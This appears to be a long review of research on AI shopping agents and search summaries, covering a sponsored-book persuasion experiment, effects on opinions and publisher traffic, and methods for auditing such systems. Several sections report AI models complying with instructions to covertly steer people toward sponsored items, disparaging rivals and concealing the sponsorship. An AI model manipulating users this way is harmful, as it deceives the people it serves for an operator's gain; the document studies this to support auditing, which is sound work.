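Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and chose one to receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

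One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten results. The other four groups chatted with an agent that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agent searched the catalogue five books at a time and showed the sponsored book first.

In the first chat group, the agent described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and the models readily complied. The researchers also warned one of these three groups about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books. In the last group, they told the agent to hide what it was doing.

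Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
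| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone added little. The search page's 22.4% was not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. The neutral chat did better than chance, but its 4.4-point lead over the search page was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so they may have missed a smaller effect of placement.

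In the same chat interface, persuasion by the agent raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. About one person in three therefore chose a sponsored book because of what the agent wrote rather than where the book appeared. The effect did not differ significantly among the five models.

People looking at five books can easily consider them all, so first place might matter more in a long list of hotels, which few travellers read to the end. It also matters more when an agent does the buying, since agents in mock shops strongly favoured certain positions.

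### How the agents persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques in the transcripts and compared how often the agents used each one for sponsored and other books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common for sponsored books. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, and descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of only 3 points.

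The agents also made the other books look worse. They added caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These techniques were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, ahead of personalisation. This is only a correlation. The agents chose their techniques during each conversation, so they may have used a different pitch with readers who seemed easy to persuade.

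Checking each claim against its source would not reveal this kind of neglect. An agent could describe a sponsored Lisbon hotel in three warm sentences and a better guesthouse as "a basic option in a residential area" without stating anything false.

Agents that hid their intent were less persuasive because they used these techniques less. The difference in personalisation fell from 65 points to 33, and the difference in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. The measured techniques and features of language accounted for more than 90% of the gap between open and hidden persuasion. In this experiment, hiding the persuasion cut sponsored choices by a third and the detection score by almost half, so an operator that hides it would lose some sales but face a lower risk of exposure.

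### Warnings and labels

Only 22% of participants exposed to ordinary persuasion reported any bias, and only 15% of those exposed to hidden persuasion did. Those who reported bias usually named the right books, so the difficulty is noticing it at all.

The share of sponsored choices was only 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly weaker than one within a single study, because the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the word "Sponsored" without realising that the agent's arguments were part of the promotion.

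Detailed disclosure may reduce a chatbot's influence more than a label does. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), chatbots argued for positions on 60 British policy issues. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a label had little effect.

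The researchers deliberately chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and the participants were not shopping. Still, the result is consistent with the book experiment. A traveller may learn more from a statement such as "We told this assistant to recommend hotels that pay us" than from a small label next to one hotel.

### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents genuinely convinced people, since those who had given in only superficially would have taken the money.

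The same figures suggest that most participants did not care much which book they got. About two thirds preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost seven times as much, and in a pilot almost everyone took the money when the offer was $2. People with weak preferences are easy to steer, but they also lose little from it, because one well-liked book may be about as good as another.

The researchers then told participants the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group and barely changed in the search group. The drop in the labelled group was as large as the others', although its participants had known about the sponsorship from the start.

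After collecting the data, the researchers learned of a logistical problem, so they paid everyone who kept a book its price in cash instead. When participants made their choices, they still believed they would receive the book.

The experiment differs from real shopping in ways that could raise or lower the measured effect. Participants were not spending their own money, so they had little reason to resist. But the researchers picked sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them. A traveller spending €300 on a hotel would probably be harder to persuade than these readers, but the study does not show by how much.

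The researchers had also predicted that people would be more likely to keep a book they had found through chat, but this did not happen. This is a reason to be cautious about Amazon's figure that customers who use its assistant spend 40% more per order. Chatting did make people more satisfied with the experience, but no more confident that the book suited them.

### Summaries and opinions

AI summaries can also influence people who are not shopping. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the rest had none. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

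The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary:

d = (average with the summary − average without it) / standard deviation

A value of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
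| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries about harms also clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. However, when the researchers compared the two kinds directly, they found no significant difference on any outcome, so the study does not establish that warnings persuade better.

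Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. The increase was clear only for summaries about harms, at 0.17 standard deviations.

Summaries about benefits influenced attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more. In practice, people who are new to a topic may also see more summaries, because they probably type full questions more often.

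The summaries in this experiment were deliberately one-sided, and a balanced overview would presumably shift opinions less. The experiment also compared them only with a page that had no summary. A paragraph by a human editor in the same place might have had the same effect, so the experiment does not show that AI writing is especially persuasive.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much longer experiment found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot, then a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

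The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they place people in conversations that chatbot users can't be forced to have.

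The 21 points are in line with other research on open persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, by about 5 points according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Yet Tadepalli sees no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies, even though every political campaign could use the technology.

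### Why books and politics gave different results

The book experiment and the eight-week experiment, which seem to conflict, each tested a more open and a more covert kind of persuasion. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added, compared with the neutral chat in the case of the book experiment.

| | More open persuasion | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of a book | 34 | 14 |
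| View on an economic policy | 21 | 1 |

The two rows are not strictly comparable, because choosing a product and answering a policy question are different outcomes. The agents in the "open" book group were free to argue as hard as they liked, but they did not announce that they were promoting anything.

Covert persuasion was much weaker in both experiments, probably because an agent that has to avoid suspicion can say less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes much of AI's advantage over people to how much information it provides. Chatbots in the British study became less persuasive when they disclosed their instructions, so being open about the aim does not itself persuade people.

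Exposure also differs. Everyone in the book experiment asked for recommendations and received a pitch, whereas the covert political chatbot could present its arguments only when its topic came up. Experiments like this usually average over the whole group, including people who never raise the subject. If the topic came up with only one user in ten and moved that user by 0.34 standard deviations (invented figures), the average would be 0.034, the same as the actual result. The small figure could therefore mean that covert arguments do not work, or that few people encountered them.

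Existing preferences probably matter too. The political chatbot argued against a view the user already held, and the user could hear other opinions throughout the eight weeks. The readers had no fixed view about most of the books, and the agent supplied both the list and the descriptions, so it only had to influence a choice between five acceptable options. The same reasoning would explain why search summaries about benefits had the largest effect on people who knew little about the issue.

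Timing may add to the difference. People chose a book within minutes of reading the pitch, so its effect had little time to fade. The open political conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, and it is uncertain how much of the 21 points would last.

The argument that users can avoid open persuasion is fairly reassuring about politics but much less so about shopping, because someone who asks a booking site's assistant for a hotel is inviting it to persuade them. An AI Overview is also harder to avoid than a debate, because it appears above the search results without the user asking for it.

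### Fewer visits to websites

The best evidence on visits comes from a field experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or were unsure.

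Overviews were due to appear in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on 0.38 unpaid links to other websites on average, compared with 0.61 when the extension had removed it:

reduction = (0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 = 38%

People visited no outside website through an unpaid link in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% of searches without it. The two groups behaved alike in searches that produced no overview, where the extension had nothing to remove. A gap there would have suggested that the groups differed for some other reason. In a later version of the paper, Agarwal and Sen estimate the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

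People did not search more often when overviews were on, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Across all searches, including those that produced no overview, the normal group averaged 0.52 clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group without overviews. This is closer than the 38% to the loss a typical website would see, and it will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

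The loss came almost entirely from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. Overviews lower down made no difference. However, Google decides where to put each overview, so the searches with a lower one may have been of a different kind. Agarwal and Sen did not randomise the position, whereas Xu, Dash and colleagues did in their experiment on opinions.

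Clicks on adverts did not measurably change, which would suit Google because it earns money from adverts, not from visits to publishers. But people clicked on an advert in only about 2% of the searches with overviews, so the experiment could have missed a modest change.

### Do users gain anything?

People in the two groups gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience.

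That conclusion is sound for what the survey measured, but a five-point rating of Google as a whole may not reflect a few seconds saved on some searches. Users clicked less and were just as satisfied, which could count as a small gain. The survey also measured how people felt about their searches, not whether they found correct answers.

The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. They made only 0.36 clicks per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. They were also much less satisfied than the other two groups. Many dropped out or installed other software to avoid AI Mode, so those who remained are not a random sample. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat this result as exploratory. The result has become more relevant since Google merged AI Mode with AI Overviews.

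### What people click on

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 without changing what anyone saw. The panel, designed to be representative of the population, made 91,121 visits to Google's results pages. About 18% of the searches produced an overview.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

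These differences do not prove that the overview caused people to click less. Google shows overviews mainly for questions, and people may need to visit fewer websites to answer a simple question, even without an overview. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the query and each person's habits, but the searches may have differed in other ways.

The field experiment suggests that such differences between searches explain little of the gap. When the extension removed the overviews, the affected searches led to an average of 0.61 clicks, close to the 0.66 for searches that never had an overview.

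The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, and overviews change often. They also counted only the first three cited sources. But Agarwal and Sen's field experiment confirms that few people use these links, as citations in overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. The two figures are compatible because the 1% is a share of page visits and the 8% is a share of clicks.

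Citations therefore bring publishers few visitors. They also do little to protect readers from unsupported claims, because very few readers open the cited page to check.

### What publishers lose

Some publishers and analysts have reported much larger losses. *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) mentions reports of falls of up to 55% over three years. Such falls can have many causes besides AI Overviews, such as readers moving to social media or asking ChatGPT instead.

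Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tried to separate these causes by comparing traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages, which the American launch of AI Overviews presumably did not affect. Agarwal and Sen call this approach compelling, but point out that something else could have changed English traffic over the same period. For example, if English speakers switched to chatbots faster than other readers, the estimated effect of the overviews would wrongly include those lost visits. The study has the advantage of using a website's real traffic instead of the behaviour of paid volunteers.

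Google said in August 2025 that total clicks from its search engine were stable from year to year and that "high-quality clicks" had increased, but it published few details. Total clicks could be stable even if overviews reduce clicks per search, because people may be searching more for other reasons. If clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, searches would have to rise by about 23% to keep the total the same. Some websites could also lose many clicks while others gain them, even if the total is stable.

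The second claim fits the experiment less well. Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked through to a website stayed just as long, and left immediately just as often, whether or not they had seen overviews.

When a publisher loses a visit, it loses advertising income and a chance to gain a subscriber, become better known and learn what the visitor likes to read. AI companies could replace some of the advertising income, but Agarwal and Sen doubt that their payments would replace these relationships with readers. Large publishers are also better placed than small ones to negotiate such deals. If many good publishers refuse to supply their work, AI answers may get worse.

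### Can attention become more concentrated?

Many people worry that agents will direct more and more attention to a few well-known sites and products. Pattison and colleagues, for example, suggest that lost visits may change large websites only modestly but cause many small ones to disappear. Readers would then have fewer places to come across an unfamiliar view.

The field experiment gives only indirect evidence on whether small websites lose more traffic than large ones. When an overview appeared at the top, clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the first result, from 0.09 to 0.04 for the second and from 0.05 to 0.02 for the third. Each lost roughly half its clicks. But a result's position is not a reliable guide to the website's size, since a small website can come first for an unusual search. Even an equal percentage loss could do more harm to a small publisher, which may have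 no other income.

Han and colleagues showed mathematically that retraining a system on choices it influenced can narrow the range of items on offer. They also describe a smaller feedback loop for each user, in which the system exaggerates the habits already in that user's history. For example, someone who has booked three beach hotels might see few hotels of any other kind.

A simple example shows how quickly the larger loop could work. Suppose two hotels have 60% and 40% of past bookings, and the agent favours the popular one in proportion to the square of its share, s:

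new share = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

If every user follows the agent and the platform retrains on the bookings, the first hotel's share goes from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The squaring rule is invented, and the share would grow more slowly under a weaker rule or if some users ignored the agent's advice. But it can grow this way even if the first hotel is no better than the second.

Sponsorship could start the same process. In the book experiment, the researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Under ordinary persuasion, these books received 61% of the choices, so the average sponsored book was chosen about six times as often as the average unsponsored one. A system later trained on those choices would treat the sponsored books as popular unless the platform recorded that its own agent had promoted them. Without that record, the advertiser could keep some of its advantage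 after it stopped paying.

Experiments show that many people follow an agent's advice on a minor purchase and that summaries reduce visits to other sites. The evidence for narrowing through retraining, by contrast, is mainly mathematical, although Han and colleagues cite related work in which models got worse after repeated training on model-generated text or data. Their analysis covers only recommenders. An assistant that answers a typed request has more information about what the user wants, so it may look beyond the most popular hotels when a traveller asks for a quiet guesthouse.

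A platform could test whether its agent concentrates attention on fewer items by training two copies of its recommendation system, one on the choices of people who used the agent and one on the choices of people randomly assigned to ordinary search. The agent is concentrating attention if the first copy recommends a narrower range of items than the second and the gap widens with each round of training.

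## How can an outsider audit such a system?

An audit is a systematic test of a deployed system or model, often made without access to its internals. Suppose the owner of a Lisbon guesthouse suspects that a booking site's assistant favours hotel chains. Asking the assistant for a room a few times would not be enough to show whether it does. Auditors have better methods, each of which supports a different kind of conclusion.

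### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Operator's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping one attribute | Whether a detail such as the seller's name changes the choice | How much this matters in daily use | Needed only inside a live product |
| Matching items in natural results | Whether some sources beat equally good rivals | Why they win | Needed if the platform hides rejected items |
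| Crawling a live product | What an anonymous visitor sees | What logged-in users see and do | Not needed, but the operator can block the crawler |
| Test accounts | Whether a user's history or profile changes the answer | How common such users are | Not needed |
| Panels of real users | What people see and click on in daily use | What causes their behaviour | Not needed |
| Randomised experiments | How a change to the interface affects people | Effects that appear after the experiment ends | Needed to change the agent itself |

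A swap gives the clearest evidence of a cause because it changes only one thing. But the auditor writes the instructions and builds the list of items, so the result applies to the model but may not apply to a product that uses it.

Matching comes closer to real use. Song and colleagues could do it because they ran the agents themselves and kept every search result. Commercial products reveal much less. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited shopping advice from OpenAI and Google through both their consumer websites and their APIs, which developers use to send requests from their own software. ChatGPT's API returned about 37 pages per question and cited about three of them, so an auditor can compare the chosen pages with the rejected ones. Gemini's API gave no separate list of search results.

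Crawling takes a lot of engineering. Xu and colleagues programmed their software to type Google searches one character at a time, with random pauses, and to retry up to 20 times when Google showed a CAPTCHA.

Outsiders can also run randomised experiments, as Agarwal and Sen did with a browser extension that removed AI Overviews. An extension can hide or move what the operator sends, but it can't show what the agent would have written under different instructions.

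The methods work best together. To investigate the guesthouse owner's suspicion, an auditor could crawl the site to see whether chains appear unusually often, then swap hotel names in a laboratory test to see whether the names could be the reason.

### Random variation between runs

For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They asked each engine every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers from the same engine to the same question, asked from the same country, named different first items 32% of the time.

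The number of runs an auditor needs depends on how much more often the top item comes first than the runner-up. In about seven out of ten cases, this lead was at least 40 percentage points, and eight runs almost always identified the top item. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. In close cases, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend reporting how often each item comes first instead of naming a single top item.

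Some differences between engines are systematic. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

The sources a system cites also vary between runs. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.32 to 0.43 between the sources cited when the same question was repeated on the same day, where 1 means identical sources. Minici and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.8 when they repeated news requests to GPT-4o Mini. Auditors therefore have to measure the variation in each system they test. They may also need more runs for obscure subjects. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that results from small communities were much less reproducible than those from large ones.

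In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, questions the researchers wrote produced more stable answers than questions from existing collections. An audit based on questions the auditors wrote themselves may therefore make a product look more consistent than it is for its users.

### Personalisation and location

Most audits send each question to a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, but many users have accounts that store their history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same questions into their own accounts. When the question asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from the API, which had no user history, but only 35% of the users' answers. Part of this gap may come from the products' hidden instructions rather than users' histories, because the comparison changed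 both.

The researchers also simulated users by adding past conversations or a short personal profile to each question. The profiles tended to produce more varied answers than real accounts. A test account can exaggerate personalisation as well as miss it, so auditors need some data from real users to check their simulations.

Location had a smaller effect on average in Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data. But for about one question in six, switching between Germany and the United States clearly changed the answers on at least one engine. A hotel search would probably be among the queries more sensitive to location.

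### Silent model updates

A model can change during an audit without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial model services over more than four months. The checks tracked the probabilities that each model gave to its next token and found 37 suspected changes. Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's output. It looks for inputs on which a model is close to switching between two outputs, because even a small update can change which one it produces.

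Both methods monitor APIs, and outsiders know less about the consumer products. According to *Sources of Truth* (2026), none of the three developers it examined discloses which model version serves free users who are not logged in. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a company's compliance documents may describe a different model from the one the company now runs.

Updates also make it hard to repeat an earlier audit. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, whereas the original study's results implied about 71%. They suspect that the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions of the model. The web changes too. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after two months and found that the AI systems retrieved noticeably different websites, although their answers covered much the same topics.

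An auditor can reduce the effect of system updates on a test by alternating its conditions. If requests with the real and swapped names run in the same hour, an update affects both about equally. Rerunning a fixed set of questions every day also helps the auditor notice when the system has changed.

### The API and the consumer product

APIs are convenient for auditors, but they don't reproduce what consumers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 shopping questions to ChatGPT's website, and sent each one to its API a fraction of a second after the website answered. On average, only 12.0% of the websites cited in either answer appeared in both. Random variation explains part of this low overlap, since repeated answers from ChatGPT's own website overlapped by only 26.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 14.8% and 29.8%. The researchers also had to guess which model ChatGPT's website was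 using.

In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues asked 50 health questions through both an API and the product, using the same model version. With GPT-5.4, the overlap in cited pages was 10.9% between the two channels and 17% to 18% within each one. The medical content differed much less, with an overlap of 59% between the channels and 62% within them. An API may therefore be a reasonable guide to a product's advice but a poor guide to the sources it shows. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also found little overlap in sources.

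Auditors can't correct for the difference between ChatGPT and the API with a fixed adjustment, because the difference can reverse from one model to the next. ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder to read with GPT-5.4.

Auditors also can't rely on asking the model about its preferences. Khan and colleagues found that how closely stated preferences matched actual choices varied widely between models and types of source.

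### When the judge is a language model

Audits can produce thousands of answers, so researchers often have a second language model label them. This can go badly wrong. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the sponsored-flight experiments from the published description, their first version contained three mistakes, none of which produced an error message.

The judge, a reasoning model, first had a limit of 64 tokens per label. It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded the reply as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original results implied about 65%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens solved the problem.

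Another mistake involved models that put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software read only the usual field, so it saved an empty reply and never sent it to the judge. This lowered the measured rate at which these models mentioned the sponsor.

The judge also received some models' private reasoning along with their answers. The reasoning repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, which the judge took as evidence that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. As a result, the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%.

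An auditor can catch the first two mistakes by counting empty and unclear results before calculating any rates. To catch the third, someone has to read a sample of exactly what the judge received.

Judges can disagree even when the software works. Three judges assessed the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. But all three found that the rate fell to between 1.0% and 1.9% when the user asked for a comparison table. A large difference between two conditions is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes in both.

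People should also check some of the labels. Xu and colleagues checked 20 claims from each of their five categories, because a random sample of 100 would have contained only one or two from the rarest.

### How many requests are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in how often an agent selects sellers A and B. The auditor collects requests for which both sellers have equally good offers, and has the agent choose between them twice for each request, once with A's offer first and once with B's. An agent that always takes the first offer will choose each seller once, which counts as a draw, so position can't favour either seller overall.

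Let a be the share of requests in which the agent chooses A both times, and b the share in which it chooses B both times. The difference in selection is a − b, and the number of requests needed is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a + b − (a − b)²] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Assume that A wins 20% of requests, B wins 15% and the other 65% are draws (invented figures). The agent then selects A in 52.5% of runs and B in 47.5%, and the calculation is:

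n = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

To detect a 5-point difference when 65% of requests are draws, the auditor needs about 1,090 requests, or 2,180 runs. If only 5% were draws, the same difference would take about 2,970 requests. A 10-point difference with 65% draws would take about 270.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent. If the auditor writes four versions of each request with different cities, the four results will probably be similar. If their correlation is 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 1,740. An auditor who tests many pairs of sellers also needs a stricter significance threshold, because 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if the agent favoured no seller.

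This design shows whether A's offers win more often, but not whether A's name is the reason. To test the name, the auditor would also run each request with the names swapped, making four runs per request. A longer list needs a full rotation, like the one Song and colleagues used. On a live booking site, an outsider can't set the order, and can only record it and compare items that appeared in the same position.

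### What operators can measure

An operator can change its product for a random share of users and watch what they do. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Microsoft does this with a measure called Session Success Rate. Clicks had become a poor measure of success because an AI answer can satisfy users who don't click on anything.

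Trained judges watch recordings of complete search sessions and decide whether each search succeeded. Microsoft uses their labels to train a model that predicts success from clicks, scrolling, time on the page and reworded searches. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity, and its score is the average of its searches:

session success = searches predicted to be successful / all searches in the session

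In the judges' sample, 53.2% of searches without a click were successful, while 6.5% of searches with a click were unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for all users.

The predictions are only moderately accurate. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to successes and failures, was 0.75 for all searches and 0.68 for those without a click. Guessing would score 0.5 in both cases. Such a rough measure can still be useful in experiments with a very large number of searches. Across about 4,000 experiments, Session Success Rate showed a statistically significant change about 2.5 times as often as an older measure, the number of sessions per user. This shows that the newer measure is more sensitive, but not that it better measures what users need.

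Other operators ask users for ratings. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes data from an unnamed company's search engine, where a pop-up under each AI overview asked participants to rate it from one to five. The researchers could compare each rating with what the person had done on the page.

### Would a persuasive wrong answer count as a failure?

Microsoft's measure would probably count a persuasive but wrong answer as a success. When a user clicks nothing, the signs of success are spending some time on the results, not scanning far down the page and not rewording the search in a way that suggests a struggle. A user who believes a false answer will often behave this way.

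The human judges may not notice the mistake either. Hwang and colleagues explain that the judges infer success from what they can observe in the session and do not survey users. Unless a judge checks the facts, they cannot tell a satisfied user who was misled from one who was well informed. Users who suspect a mistake and search again might even lower the score, if the model classifies the new search as a sign of struggle.

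Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness, because people rate an answer before they find out that it was wrong. The traveller learns weeks after the session that the hotel is noisy. A booking site could detect some of this harm by linking the agent's recommendations to later cancellations, complaints and guest reviews, but an outsider could not, because only the site has data on which guests followed its agent's advice.

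### The data an auditor would need

| Data | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The agent's searches and every item they returned, in order | Did the search miss the guesthouse, or did the agent reject it? |
| Scores and decisions at each filtering and ranking step | Which step removed it? |
| System prompts, model versions and the dates of changes | Did the operator tell the agent to favour certain hotels? |
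| The commission and any advertising payment for each item | Do profitable hotels beat equally good ones? |
| What users saw and chose, with later complaints and cancellations | Did the recommendation serve them well? |
| Results of the operator's experiments, including abandoned ones | Did the operator know about a problem? |

Auditors also need a way to run their own tests, because logs can't show what the agent would have done if a hotel had paid no commission. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of health chatbots let outsiders run large-scale tests under the same conditions as the consumer product. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend urgent care for a blood clot in the lungs. Outside researchers have no standard way to recreate such a conversation. Xu and colleagues call for APIs designed for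 audits, or agreements to share data with researchers. EU law already entitles researchers to some data about ChatGPT.

### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Search logs can reveal illnesses, debts and travel plans, and removing names may not protect people whose searches identify them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with the same overall distribution. But much of the data in the table isn't personal. An operator could disclose its system prompts, model versions and commission rates without revealing anything about its users.

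Those same items are often trade secrets. Microsoft gave the 2.5-fold ratio but kept the underlying counts confidential, even in a paper about its methods. An operator could show the data to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would have to trust the auditor's conclusions. Test access exposes fewer trade secrets, because an auditor can learn whether commission affects the ranking without seeing the formula.

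Publishing an audit can also help people manipulate the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that their data on which sources appear in shopping advice could help companies optimise their content, and that those with the most resources would benefit most. They published anyway because they consider this knowledge necessary for independent auditing. Operators can also manipulate an audit by tuning the agent to known test questions or by responding differently to traffic that looks like a crawler's.

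Auditors can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but then other researchers can't check their work. NewsGuard faced this criticism after it tested chatbots on Russian propaganda without publishing all its questions. One compromise is for auditors to publish each set of questions once they have replaced it.

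## Who should the agent serve, and what does the law require?

An audit might show that a booking site's assistant favours hotels that pay a higher commission. Whether this is wrong depends on whom the assistant should serve, which operators have so far mostly decided for themselves. Some researchers want to give users their own agents. Regulators have mainly applied older rules on advertising, competition and platforms to operators' agents.

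### The case for user-side agents

A user-side agent acts for one person across many platforms. A traveller who wants a quiet room in Lisbon could send one to several booking sites and a guesthouse's own website, none of which would write its instructions. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls this an agent advocate and contrasts it with a platform agent, which a platform company controls and designs for its own benefit.

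Kapoor and colleagues distinguish go-betweens that represent one client, as a lawyer does, from those that deal with both sides, as a matchmaker does. They argue that today's platforms are the second kind, but also set the terms and pursue their own interests, and that agents would give them more power. For example, an Airbnb guest can currently arrange a second stay directly with the owner, but a guest who leaves every booking to Airbnb's agent may never get the chance. The agent would also learn the user's habits over several years, which would make it more useful, but also harder to leave and better at persuading that user.

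The experiment with sponsored books partly supports this worry, but flat descriptions of the other books predicted people's choices better than personal appeals did. An agent may therefore not need to know its users well to steer them.

Lazar and other colleagues made a related argument in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024). Conventional recommenders infer what people want from their clicks, which gives platforms a reason to track them. A language model can instead ask people what they want and look for it. Agents follow stated wishes, sometimes too literally, but this approach still depends on people knowing what they want and saying it.

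Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because platforms already have the users, the data and the money. To prevent this, they propose open technical standards, public access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

### Can agents open closed platforms?

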